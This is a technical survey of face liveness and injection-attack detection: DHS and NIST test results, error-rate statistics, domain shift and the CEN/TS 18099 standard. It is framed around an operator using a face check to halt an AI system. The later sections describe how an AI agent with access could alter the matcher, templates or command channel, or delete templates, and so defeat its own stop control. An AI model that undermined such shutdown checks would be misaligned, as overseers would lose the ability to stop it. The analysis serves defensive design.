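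Its first round, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, covered 21 systems, about 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks, according to *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. Six of the systems were active and were tested on live volunteers. The other fifteen were passive and were tested on pictures taken beforehand, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. Howard and colleagues add that those pictures were taken in good light under staff supervision. This probably improved the passive systems' results, since a later study by Howard and colleagues found more false alarms in dim light.

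DHS wanted both error rates below 3%. None of the active systems met that target for BPCER. Depending on the system and the phone, they rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, with a median of about 15% across systems. They were also slow, taking from 22 to nearly 40 seconds on average. The error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. A company seems likely to give the power to halt its whole AI system to a few senior staff, who may well be in the age group that the check rejects most often.

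The active systems did better at catching attacks, and two of the six stopped every attack. Of the 12 pairings of a system with a phone, ten met the 3% benchmark on the simplest class of attack and six met it on the two more sophisticated classes.

Genuine users had an easier time with the passive systems. The median system rejected none of them, although the worst rejected 38%. Two passive systems also stopped every attack, but only 21 of the 45 combinations DHS examined met the attack benchmark. The median error rate on cheap attacks using prints and screens was 2%, but one system missed 88% of them.

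DHS concluded that both active and passive checks can provide strong security, and two systems of each kind did have a perfect record. But the group, which was supposed to be state of the art, also included at least one system that almost any photograph would fool.

### The 2025 Rally

DHS followed up with the Remote Identity Validation Rally in 2025. The liveness results, published in 2026, covered six active and twelve passive systems. Paravision (2026), one of the vendors, says the test used 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A covered cheap attacks such as printouts and screen replays, Class B covered moderate ones such as masks, and Class C covered attacks that needed expensive methods or special hardware.

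For each measure, DHS set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that, of the six active systems, two met the threshold for APCER and another met the goal. Only two met the threshold for BPCER. Most of the twelve passive systems accepted genuine users reliably enough but let too many attacks through. Eight met at least the threshold for BPCER, but only one met the threshold for APCER.

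DHS published the results under code names, and some vendors then identified themselves. These are the three best-documented systems:

| System | Kind | BPCER | APCER | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-A 5 (Idemia) | Active | 4.8% | 3.3% | 23 seconds |
| PAD-A 2 (Identy) | Active | 6% | 0% | 18 seconds |
| PAD-P 9 (Paravision) | Passive | Below 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.3 seconds |

PAD-A 5 met every threshold, but it would turn away about one genuine operator in 21 and accept one attack in 30. It would have failed both 3% benchmarks in the earlier demonstration. The Rally's BPCER threshold was 5%, and its APCER threshold must have been at least 3.3%, since PAD-A 5 met it. DHS had evidently relaxed its minimum standards between the two programmes, so a pass in the Rally does not by itself show that the technology has improved.

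PAD-A 2 missed no attacks. It also had the highest user satisfaction of the active systems, at 96.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Its one failure was rejecting 6% of genuine users, when the threshold allowed 5%. That is a minor drawback for a company opening bank accounts if the system catches every attack, but someone trying to stop an agent would have about a 1 in 17 chance of being rejected after 18 seconds and needing another 18 seconds to try again.

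Judging by its test results, PAD-P 9 looks the best suited to an emergency. It would wrongly flag fewer than one genuine operator in 200, and it had the lowest miss rate of the passive systems. Paravision describes it as about ten times faster than PAD-A 5, but the comparison isn't fair because DHS timed the whole transaction for active systems and only the running of the software for passive ones. PAD-P 9's time of 2.3 seconds may therefore leave out the time it takes to hold up a phone and get a usable picture.

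Paravision's was the only one of the twelve passive systems to meet the APCER threshold, while three of the six active systems met or beat it. By Paravision's account, the next best passive system had a miss rate eight times higher than its own, which would put it at around 14%. Paravision's chief product officer said it is "simply no longer the case" that passive checks are the weaker option, but these results support that only for his company's system. On this evidence, the choice of vendor matters more than whether the check is active or passive. The named results are also skewed towards good ones, because a vendor with a bad result has every reason to stay anonymous.

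The three attack classes did not consistently rank attacks by how hard they were to detect. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the vendor Aware says that its passive system blocked every Class C attack. But PAD-P 9 was the only passive system to meet the APCER threshold, so Aware's must have missed a fair number of the cheaper attacks in Class A or B. An attack that costs a lot to prepare may still be easy for a particular detector to spot, so a buyer can't assume from the Class C result alone that the system would stop a printed photo.

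An impostor's chance of success also grows with repeated attempts. If each attack on PAD-P 9 had a 1.7% chance of success, independent of the others, five tries would give an impostor a chance of 1 − 0.983⁵, or about 8%. In practice, tries with the same mask aren't independent, because a mask that has worked once is likely to work again. The FIDO Alliance requires identity-checking systems to allow no more than five transactions, which limits this risk. But a limit on attempts also applies to the real operator, who may need several in a dark room.

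### What a run of zero misses can show

Several of these systems missed no attacks at all, which doesn't mean that their true miss rate is zero. Suppose a system passes a given type of attack with probability *p*, and a tester makes *n* independent attacks of that type. The chance that the system stops all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect record would be only 5% likely:

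(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system stops all 300 attacks in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gives the 0.6% bound for the 500 error-free face comparisons by Benjamin and colleagues.

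The rule also corrects a misleading margin of error in the NIST tables. Ngan and colleagues give a margin with each APCER, and they list "0 ± 0" for the algorithm that caught every silicone mask. They estimated the margins by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test scores and seeing how much the error rate varied. If the original results contain no misses, neither can the samples, so the margin is zero however small the test was. By the rule of three, the upper bound with no misses is about 1.4% for the 207 masks and about 0.2% for the 1,417 print and screen photos.

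For the Homeland Security demonstration, the bounds depend on how DHS divided its attacks. If it spread 1,200 of them evenly over the six active systems and the three attack classes, each system would have faced about 67 attacks per class. A system that stopped every attack in a class would still have an upper bound of 4.5% on its error rate for that class, above the 3% benchmark it had supposedly met.

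This kind of testing cannot practically demonstrate very low error rates. Testers can show fairly easily that a face matcher meets the US limit of one false match in 10,000, because a computer can compare every stored face with every other. Showing an equally low miss rate for masks would take 30,000 consecutive failed attacks, more than the whole NIST collection contains across its nine categories of attack.

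Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that the attacks are independent. If the 207 mask pictures showed only ten different masks (an invented figure), and a detector either recognised a mask in all its pictures or in none, the effective sample would be closer to ten than to 207. With *n* = 10, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%. FIDO certification requires at least 15 people in its attack tests. If the results depended entirely on whose face the attacker copied, a perfect record across 15 people would give an upper bound of about 18%, well above the 7% limit. The true bound should lie between the values for fully independent and fully dependent attacks, but we can't tell where from the total number of attacks.

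The rule of three also doesn't cover attacks that the tester left out. The *n* attacks are a sample of one type, prepared in certain ways, and the bound applies only to more attacks like them. For example, the Alice Biometrics algorithm in the NIST test stopped all 1,417 print and screen photos, which puts its miss rate for that type below about 0.2%. With false alarms held to the same 1%, it missed 52% of the Type 1 attacks and 56% of Type 4. If NIST had tested only photos, the results would not have revealed those failures, even with another 10,000 photos.

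## Why a good test result may not hold in a new setting

A test can also miss a weakness because of where the testers took their pictures. Suppose an engineer films genuine faces beside a window and films attacks in a laboratory with yellow ceiling lights. A network can separate the two sets perfectly by measuring the colour of the light, and it will do just as well on other pictures from the same two rooms. But in a control room with yellow lights, it will flag every operator as an attack.

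Researchers call this problem domain shift. The pictures a detector receives in use differ from the ones it was trained on, perhaps because the camera, the room or the attacker's printer has changed, and the pattern it learned no longer separates live faces from copies. Real shortcuts are usually harder to spot than yellow light. Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, warn that a cue that works within one dataset may reflect how researchers collected the pictures as much as the attacks. A plot in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* shows that pictures cluster by source dataset even in the output of the network that did best on familiar data.

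### Testing on an unseen dataset

The standard test for domain shift uses four public datasets: MSU-MFSD, CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and OULU-NPU. Each has its own cameras, lighting and attack materials. Researchers train a detector on three of them, test it on the fourth, do this for each of the four in turn and average the results. The score for each run is usually the half total error rate:

half total error rate = (APCER + BPCER) ÷ 2

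A detector that passes everybody scores 50%, about the same as one that guesses. A score of 10% could mean that a detector misses 10% of attacks and rejects 10% of genuine users, or that it misses 20% of attacks and rejects no genuine users. The score also pools different types of attack, which in these four datasets are all prints and replays. The newest dataset dates from 2017. A low average therefore shows only that a detector works across four fairly old sets of print and replay attacks.

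The July 2026 benchmark, *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, used a harder version. It trained on one dataset at a time and tested on each of the other three, which gives 12 pairs. It covered 24 large pretrained networks, all left unchanged apart from a small final layer, and two detectors built for liveness, DeepPixBiS and FSFM-FAS. These are the average error rates for four of them, calculated in the same way as the half total error rate:

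| Network | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| InternViT-6B | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| FSFM-FAS | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| DeepPixBiS | 3.4% | 43.1% |

InternViT-6B had the lowest error on familiar data, and a buyer who saw only those results would probably choose it. On unfamiliar data, its error was 20 times as high, and a CLIP network about one-sixtieth of its size did slightly better. After training on Replay-Attack, DeepPixBiS made no errors on that dataset but scored between 47% and 61% on the other three, which is about as good as random guessing.

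Training on pictures from several cameras did not guarantee good results on other datasets. OULU-NPU contains pictures from six phones, but InternViT-6B's error rate on the other datasets averaged about 43% after training on it, compared with about 25% after training on CASIA-FASD.

Part of the gap comes from the benchmark's design, which did not let the large networks adapt to the task. Yusuf and colleagues made small adjustments throughout a CLIP network and also trained it to predict the features of hidden patches of a face from the visible ones. Its error on the same 12 pairs averaged 11.4%. Training on three datasets instead of one lowered the average to 3.74%, and adding a fourth, CelebA-Spoof, lowered it to 2.35%. But when they tested the detector on the much larger CelebA-Spoof without training on it, it missed 11.3% of attacks and rejected 10.2% of genuine faces.

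Even these scores are somewhat optimistic. Yusuf and colleagues used labelled pictures from the held-out dataset to choose which version of their network to keep, though not to train it. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* set its threshold on the test pictures, at the point where the two error rates were equal. A company installing a detector in a new control room would have to collect and label attacks there before it could do either.

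The same April 2026 paper lists averages as low as 1.3%, for a model with 3.1 billion parameters. Such figures are hard to compare because some methods had more training data than others. For example, the paper gives 3.0% for a method called FLIP, and Yusuf and colleagues list the same result among methods that also trained on CelebA-Spoof.

### Learning genuine faces instead of attacks

*DINOFAS*, the November 2026 method that centres its training on genuine faces, turns each picture into a list of numbers *z* and compares it with a single learned list *c*, which serves as the model of a live face. It scales both lists to length 1 and measures the distance between them:

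*d* = ‖ *z*/‖*z*‖ − *c*/‖*c*‖ ‖

The distance runs from 0, when the two lists point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes the distance below 0.5 for genuine faces (an angle of about 29 degrees) and above 1.6 for attacks (about 106 degrees). In use, the system flags any picture too far from *c*, whatever the kind of attack.

The network still needs examples of attacks for the second half of that training. A separate branch learns to classify the type of attack but is prevented from changing the shared network. When the branch was allowed to change it, the average error rose from 9.1% to 13.3%, which supports the idea that learning the details of known attacks makes a detector worse in new settings.

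The 9.1% is the average error on the standard test, which holds out each of four datasets in turn: 3.8% on MSU-MFSD, 7.6% on CASIA-FASD, 7.8% on OULU-NPU and 17.3% on Replay-Attack. *DINOFAS* had the lowest average in its own comparison, but Yusuf and colleagues did much better in the same month with a network that classified faces as live or fake. Modelling genuine faces is sensible, but these results don't show that it beats ordinary classification.

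Results for new cameras are more encouraging. *DINOFAS* had an error of only 0.17% when its training data included OULU-NPU pictures from five phones and the test used the sixth, compared with 7.8% when it was trained without any OULU-NPU pictures. For this detector, most of the difficulty of a new dataset must come from something other than the phone. When the phone, surroundings and attack materials all changed together within OULU-NPU, the detector missed 5% of attacks and rejected 0.8% of genuine faces.

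A good result also may not hold for types of attack that were missing from the training data. On a dataset with 14 types of attack, *DINOFAS* had an average error of 4.3% when the type being tested was left out of training, but the error ranged from 0% to nearly 20% depending on the type. It was 9.9% on printed photos and 0.4% on silicone masks, so the cheaper attack was harder to catch. Yusuf and colleagues reported errors of 0.2% on both photos and masks, and 9.2% on replays.

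Masks can also vary widely. *Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection* (2025) found that existing detectors did well on masks from a familiar dataset but much worse on another dataset, whose masks could be much more realistic than any in training.

In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) tested five published detectors on a kind of mask that none of them had been trained on. Each detector came in four versions, already trained on public datasets, with a different dataset left out of each. The team reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks a detector misses equals the share of genuine faces it rejects. Average rates ranged from about 2% to 28% across the ways of presenting the mask. In the condition where the best detector scored 1.95%, the worst scored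 17.4%.

That 17.4% is an average over four versions whose error rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20.8 percentage points. Since no error rate can be negative, at least one version must have had an error above 35%. The same method could be useful or nearly useless depending on which public datasets its developers trained it on, and a buyer may never learn which ones they used.

The low figures also warrant some caution. The dataset has about 51,000 attack images but only 28 different masks, and all the genuine faces come from 100 people who used one model of phone in an office. A detector that did well on this dataset has passed a test with a new attack, but the test didn't cover a new attack in a dark room.

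### Nine commercial systems and three phones

Research detectors may be more fragile than products, which companies can train on much larger private datasets. In September 2024, Howard and colleagues tested nine passive products from different vendors with 634 paid volunteers. Eight of the products were already in commercial use. The vendors had set them to reject 1% of genuine users.

The volunteers took pictures of themselves with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. There were three conditions:

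- Office light: the brightness was 600 to 650 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), and a staff member guided the volunteer and checked the picture.
- Low light: the staff gave the same help, but the brightness was only 0 to 20 lux.
- Automatic capture: the brightness was again 600 to 650 lux, but the volunteer followed instructions on the screen and an app took the picture by itself.

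All the volunteers tried automatic capture, and about half also did the two guided conditions. The team counted a product's failure to respond as a rejection. A product met the 3% limit only if its rejection rate stayed below 3% on every phone. The table gives each product's rejection rate on the phone where it was highest.

| Product | Office light | Automatic capture | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
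| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Share meeting the 3% limit | 78% | 44% | 11% |

There were only nine products, so 11% means one product, G. Product C rejected almost no genuine users in office light or with automatic capture, on any phone, but in low light it rejected 66% of them on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Galaxy. A company that had tested it only in office light, or in low light only on the Galaxy, would have had little warning of the problem.

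No phone was the best choice for every product. Product D had its highest rejection rates on the Galaxy, both in low light and with automatic capture. On the Galaxy, Product B did better in low light (16% rejected) than in office light (44%). These differences make it hard to write a general rule about lighting or phones that holds for a particular product.

To estimate the typical effect, Howard and colleagues fitted a model of the rejection rate *p*:

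ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = −4.27 + product + phone + condition

The condition term is 0 for office light, 0.70 for automatic capture and 1.40 for low light. The product and phone terms are 0 for a typical product and phone. Adding 0.70 to the logarithm of the odds of rejection roughly doubles the odds, and adding 1.40 multiplies them by *e*^1.40, or about four. A typical product's rejection rate therefore rises from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The model also implies that rejection rates vary almost as much between phones as between vendors.

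Across all the products and phones, the median rejection rate in low light was 4%, but a few products did so badly that the average was 14%.

The effect of automatic capture is harder to interpret. The automatic setup removed the staff member, but it also used warmer, more frontal light, and the iPhone's app cropped faces differently from the app on the other two phones. Any of these could have contributed to the extra rejections.

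This study didn't test the products against attacks, so the results don't show whether product G is unusually good in the dark or just lenient. Howard and colleagues warn that an owner who gets many complaints may loosen a fragile product's settings, which would let more attacks through even in good light. The phone can also affect security. Biometric Update reports that error rates in the earlier Homeland Security demonstration varied significantly between phones for both genuine users and attacks.

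### What an emergency could change

An operator who has to stop an AI system during a power cut may be sitting in the dark. Smoke could blur her picture, and a respirator would cover the lower half of her face, which one of the pulse checks described earlier relies on. Stress may make her move more or misread an instruction. All of these are more likely in an emergency than in a test, so it is reasonable to expect more rejections then. Support for this inference is uneven, because the study of nine products gives direct evidence about darkness but didn't include smoke, protective equipment or frightened people.

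An AI emergency can happen without a power cut or a fire. For example, an agent can delete files while everything else in the building is normal. The most ordinary risk may be that this happens at night and the company calls someone at home, who then has to do the face check on her own phone in a dark bedroom.

A low average rejection rate can hide this problem because emergencies make up so few log-ins. Suppose a company uses product C on iPhones, and 1% of log-ins happen in the dark (an invented share). If the product rejects nobody in good light and 66% of people in the dark, its overall rejection rate is 0.01 × 66%, or 0.66%, which is better than the vendor's target. But if half of emergency stop attempts happen in the dark, it will reject 33% of all emergency stop attempts. Trying again may not help much, since the room will still be dark.

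### Would a fixed console solve the problem?

A company can remove much of this variation by running the check on a fixed console. It can choose the camera, give the console its own lamp with a backup battery, and enrol only a few people. None of the studies here tested such a console, but several have findings relevant to whether it would work.

The study of nine products offers the most direct support. In office light with staff help, seven products met the 3% limit on every phone, and five rejected almost nobody. The other two, B and F, fell short despite the good light, and three more failed when an app took the pictures at the same brightness. A console would need the right product as well as a good lamp, and its operators would have no staff member beside them to check the picture.

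InternViT-6B's error is 1.6% on data like its training data and 32% elsewhere, which is indirect evidence that keeping the camera and room constant should help a great deal. But this works only if the detector has been trained on data from the console where it will be used, including attacks made in front of it. An operator who buys a finished product and bolts it to a desk gets a constant setting, but the detector may never have been trained on it.

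There is also some older evidence about enrolling only a few people. Arashloo and Kittler (2018), in *On the Use of Client-Specific Information for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, built a separate liveness model for each enrolled person, using only genuine pictures of that person. In the simplest version, a neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers *x*, and the model stores the person's average list *μ* and a table *Σ* of how her pictures vary around it. A new capture gets the score

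*D* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

The score measures how far a capture lies from the average of an operator's genuine pictures, giving less weight to differences that are common among those pictures. If operator A sometimes wears glasses, for example, glasses should raise her score only a little. The system also sets a separate threshold for each person, and it uses the identity claimed at log-in to choose the model and threshold.

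Arashloo and Kittler found that giving each person their own model and threshold improved detection by a large margin over using a single model for everyone. Their work predates today's large pretrained networks, and they describe the attacks of the time as mainly prints and replays, so the benefit might be larger or smaller now. But a separate model for each person is much more practical for five operators than for five million bank customers.

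However, a personal model could wrongly flag the real operator in an emergency. It flags anything unlike the person's usual pictures, and operator A would look different in a respirator under a flickering emergency light. A company could reduce this risk by including pictures taken in those conditions when it enrols her, though that might also make some attacks look more normal. This is an inference from how the method works.

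Having few operators also makes it easier to test for wrongful rejections. Five people could each try the console 60 times with the main lights off, and if the console never rejected them, the rule of three would put the rejection rate below about 1%. Tries by the same person aren't fully independent, but the console only has to recognise these five, so the result doesn't need to generalise to strangers.

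## False images that bypass the camera

The error rates reported so far are for attacks made in front of a camera. An impostor may also be able to carry out an injection attack, which feeds false images into the data stream behind the camera. A fixed console with a good lamp doesn't help against this, because the software never receives the camera's picture.

Ngan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack by whether the camera's sensor captures the false image. An attacker can show the camera a physical object, such as a printed photo, a tablet or a rubber mask, or can inject an image or video electronically at some point after the sensor. Ngan and colleagues were particularly concerned about personal devices, where software can't readily tell a physical camera from a "virtual" one, which is a program that imitates a camera.

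*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), makes the same division. It builds on an ISO/IEC diagram of nine points where someone could attack a biometric system. Type 1 is presenting something to the capture device, and Type 2 is replacing the captured sample before the software extracts features from it. The other seven types affect later parts, including the matcher, the stored templates and the final decision.

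### Why a liveness score doesn't cover injection

Ngan and colleagues left injection attacks out of their evaluation, so its results tell a buyer nothing about them. Suppose that a share *q* of the attacks on a system are injections and the rest are presentations. If the liveness check misses a share *a* of the presentations and a share *m* of the injections, its overall miss rate is

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qm*

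A test like NIST's measures only *a*, the miss rate for fakes shown to the camera. If *a* is 1% and the share of attacks that bypass the camera, *q*, is 20% (both figures are invented), the overall miss rate could be anything from 0.8% to 20.8%, depending on *m*, the miss rate for attacks that bypass the camera.

There is also some reason to expect *m* to be higher than *a*. Many liveness checks look for the marks that a print or screen leaves in a picture, such as flat depth or moiré bands, and these may be missing from an injected picture because it need not contain a print or screen. Carta (2025), a laboratory director who edited the European specification, notes in the talk *Injection attack* that injected footage loses little or no quality.

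PAD may still catch some injected images, and CEN accepts it as one possible defence. For example, a check that flashes random colours should reject an old recording whether it is shown to the camera or injected. But only a test that includes injected images can show how many of them a product stops.

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of *q* either. Carta quotes iProov's figure of a 783% rise in injection attacks in 2024 and Gartner's figure of a 200% rise in 2023. iProov sells protection against these attacks, and neither percentage comes with a starting number.

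According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts at the European Association for Biometrics worry about injection because an attacker who succeeds once can repeat the attack many times. Repetition is a bigger problem for a bank with millions of customers than for a console with five operators, though one success at the console might be enough to let an attacker stop or override the AI system.

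### Checking where an image came from

CEN distinguishes the false image from the method of inserting it into the data stream, and each needs its own defences. Some check where an image came from, and others examine the image itself.

A camera can prove where an image came from by signing it. In one common design, the camera holds a secret key *k*, and the verifier (the software that decides whether to accept the log-in) sends it a fresh random number *n*. The camera takes a picture *I*, computes a short digest *h*(*I*) that changes if any pixel changes, and returns the picture with a signature:

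*σ* = Sign*ₖ*(*h*(*I*), *n*)

The verifier checks *σ* with the matching public key. An altered picture fails because its digest is different, and an old picture fails because its random number is out of date.

A valid signature shows which camera took the picture, but not what was in front of it. If someone holds a photograph of operator A up to the console, the camera will sign the result like any other picture. The system therefore also needs PAD to check whether the picture shows a live person.

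Attestation, which is signed evidence about the device, covers more than the camera. A protected chip can record and sign digests of the software the device loads, and the verifier compares those digests with a list of approved versions. This can reveal that someone has replaced the console's software, but not that an approved version has a flaw.

The picture then travels from the camera to the matcher. A protected channel encrypts it and authenticates the two ends, so that nobody in between can read or change it. The channel doesn't protect the machines at either end, so it needs the other two defences.

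Temoshok and colleagues include all three in the July 2025 US guidelines, with different degrees of force. They recommend that the verifier determine the performance and integrity of the sensor and of the device it belongs to. It can do this in any of three ways:

- by using a known sensor that authenticates itself
- by relying on tests against biometric performance standards, whether by the maker or by an outside laboratory
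- by requesting signed metadata, such as an attestation, while the system is running

The second way looks weaker than the others for this purpose, because a laboratory test can show that a camera model works well, but not that the camera above operator A's screen is still in its original state.

The rules are stricter if the comparison happens on a central server. The system must then authenticate the sensor or device before it captures the face, and send all biometric information over an authenticated protected channel. It may also restrict a stored template to particular cameras or models. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing faces on the user's device where possible, because an attack on a central server could affect many more people.

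In July 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which runs a certification programme, published criteria that assessors can use to check companies against these rules, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

Suitable cameras may be harder to find. The European experts told Biometric Update that a camera's firmware could technically provide signed evidence, but that this is unlikely to become mandatory soon and many consumer cameras remain unprotected. A company would need to look for this feature when buying cameras for its consoles.

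### Detecting false footage

When nobody can verify the camera, software can still look for signs that a computer made or altered the footage. *UniAttackData+*, by Ma, Liu and colleagues, reports on a 2025 competition to detect physical and digital attacks with a single model. The paper's dataset has 18,250 genuine videos of 2,875 people from Africa, East Asia and Central Asia, and 679,097 fake videos, about 92% of them digital. Of the 54 types of attack, 14 are physical, such as prints and masks, and 40 are digital, such as face swaps, fully generated faces and small pixel changes designed to mislead a detector.

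The teams trained their entries mostly on simpler attacks. The organisers tested the entries on more advanced attacks and ranked them by average classification error rate (ACER), which, like the half total error rate, is the average of APCER and BPCER.

Of 137 teams, 12 reached the final. A team from Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University won with an ACER of 0.144%, and the runner-up, TeleAI, scored 0.178%. The median finalist scored nearly 10%, and the last one 32.8%.

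The winning entry adapted CLIP, a network pretrained to connect pictures with text. It added a second network that reconstructs pictures, to help the system learn the textures that image-generating software leaves behind. The entry's overall accuracy was 99.71%, which, together with the ACER, implies that it missed about one attack in 350 and rejected almost no genuine faces.

These scores are excellent, but the winner's equal error rate was 6.22%, which is less reassuring. That rate can't come from the same videos as the winner's ACER of 0.144%. An ACER that low means that APCER and BPCER add up to 0.288%, and the equal error rate on those videos can't be higher than that. The 6.22% presumably comes from the development data, which the organisers used to set each team's threshold. If so, the winning detector made many more errors on the development videos than on those used to calculate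 its ACER.

The third-placed team, AKLab, scored 0.53% by comparing the test samples with a cluster of known live faces and labelling the 100 nearest as genuine. This method would be hard to use at a console, which has to check one log-in at a time and has no batch of samples to rank.

All the entries analyzed only the footage, not how it reached the system. This kind of test would count unaltered footage of operator A as genuine even if it had not come from the console's camera. Detecting synthetic images can therefore supplement a check on the camera but can't replace it.

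### How laboratories test for injection

CEN/TS 18099 gives laboratories a common test for injection attacks. Until recently, each had to devise its own. As Carta describes it, the laboratory first looks for an attack that gets through and then tries to reproduce it. It rates any successful attack by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment required. The three levels of testing (basic, substantial and high) differ in the number of attacks and the days spent on them.

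This is closer to a security audit than to the error-rate tests for PAD. If a laboratory finds one repeatable attack, that finding is important even if a thousand other attempts failed. Carta adds that no system is invulnerable.

The specification doesn't cover cryptographic features or secure elements, the tamper-resistant chips that can hold a camera's key. A company that relies on signed images would need separate evidence that the signing works.

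Vendors have begun to publish results from injection tests. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia's system stopped every attack in a laboratory's injection test. However, Idemia's active liveness system missed some presentation attacks in the 2025 Rally. The two results may concern different products, but a buyer would need both kinds of evidence either way. As with presentation attacks, how much a perfect record shows depends on the number and variety of attacks tested.

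CEN approved the specification in October 2024 for provisional use, initially for three years. It planned to ask its members after two years whether to turn the document into a full European Standard, so it is due to ask them about now. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion* describes a 2025 report in which government agencies found that the specification needed more technical detail on how to validate a product.

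An international successor based on the European text, ISO/IEC 25456, has been in development since January 2025. The ISO standard, *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft in mid-2026, and its comment period had closed. Publication is planned for 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), an article sponsored by a testing laboratory.

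European law already gives the specification some force. From August 2027, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (2025) will require companies that issue legally recognised electronic certificates to follow a standard for checking identities. That standard refers to CEN/TS 18099, as Biometric Update's *IAD testing set to take off as QTSP deadline passes* explains. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports an earlier deadline, the end of 2026, for the testing itself. These rules cover confirming someone's identity before issuing a credential, so they don't require a company to test the face check on a console that controls an AI system. The company could still choose to buy a product that has passed.

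### When the AI system can change the check

A phone's face check relies on the phone's own hardware working as the manufacturer intended. That is usually reasonable. If a thief holds a photograph of the owner up to a stolen phone, for example, the camera, matcher and template still work as intended. Relying on the hardware is riskier for the console, because the AI system that operator A wants to stop may have permission to change the machines that check her face.

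In Carta's version of the nine-point diagram, the presentation-attack standard covers the first point and the injection standard covers the second. Neither biometric test covers the matcher, the template database or the decision, so a product could pass both and then run on a server that the AI system administers.

This matters even if the AI system isn't hostile. If the company also keeps its operators' templates on the old servers, the agent that is deleting files while it moves customer records may delete those templates. The matcher would then have nothing to compare operator A's face with, and she couldn't log in to stop the deletions.

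The same permissions make a successful face check less informative. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds that operator A is at the console by

P(pass | operator A is there) ÷ P(pass | an impostor is there)

Suppose the check passes the real operator 90% of the time and an impostor's attack 2% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the real operator is present by 45. Laboratories measure those rates on software that is working as designed. If the AI system can change the matcher or its threshold, the test results no longer put an upper limit on an impostor's chance of passing. In the worst case, a pass is equally likely whoever is there, so the multiplier falls to 1 and the face check provides no evidence.

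It is possible to infer a general requirement from this, although the inference comes from how the check works and not from any test on an AI system. Let *C* be the set of parts that the decision depends on, and let *W* be the set of parts that the AI system can change. The check provides independent evidence only if the two sets have nothing in common:

*W* ∩ *C* = ∅

For the console, *C* includes at least these parts:

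| Part | What the company relies on it for |
|---|---|
| Camera and console | The picture shows who is at the console now |
| Liveness check and matcher | The scores reflect that picture |
| Enrolled templates | The face stored as operator A's is hers |
| Record of authority | It lists who may give which command |
| Command channel | The order arrives complete and on time |

*W* has to include indirect control. If the AI system manages the console's administrator accounts or software updates, it can change the console even without direct access. Permission to read a secret key is as serious as permission to write it, because a signature is evidence of its source only while nobody else has the key.

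Attestation can help the company notice a change to the console, but the verifier and its list of approved software then belong in *C* too. At some point, the company has to rely on hardware or administrators that the AI system has no power over.

Temoshok and colleagues' advice to compare faces locally fits this requirement well, though they give a different reason. If the camera, matcher and five templates are all in one dedicated unit, the company has fewer machines to keep outside the AI system's permissions than if the console relies on a shared server.

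The requirement is hardest to meet where the command channel reaches the AI system, because the order has to affect the system somehow. The company can still keep the means of enforcing the order separate from the agent. For example, it can put the control that suspends the machine running the agent outside the agent's permissions, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on the agent carrying out the order.

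Separation takes extra work because someone has to update the console, replace its keys and keep its list of operators current without help from the AI agents that maintain the company's other systems. Permissions also change from one job to the next, so the company would need to compare *W* with *C* whenever it gives an AI system new permissions. The migration agent, for example, may have had no access to the templates until someone gave it control of the old servers for one night.

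## From unlocking a phone to authorising a command

Phone makers have built a face check that works separately from most of the machine it protects. An iPhone compares faces inside its Secure Enclave, a small subsystem on the main chip. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, this subsystem is isolated from the main processor and should keep sensitive data safe even if an attacker controls the kernel, the core of the operating system. Operator A's console needs something similar, since the agent she wants to stop may have permission to change other machines. But unlike a phone's owner, who unlocks her own device throughout the day, operator A may use the check only a few times a year, to give an order that affects a whole company.

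### How a phone turns a face into a key

These are the steps in Face ID, the iPhone's face check, according to Apple's *Biometric security* and Apple's *Facial matching security*:

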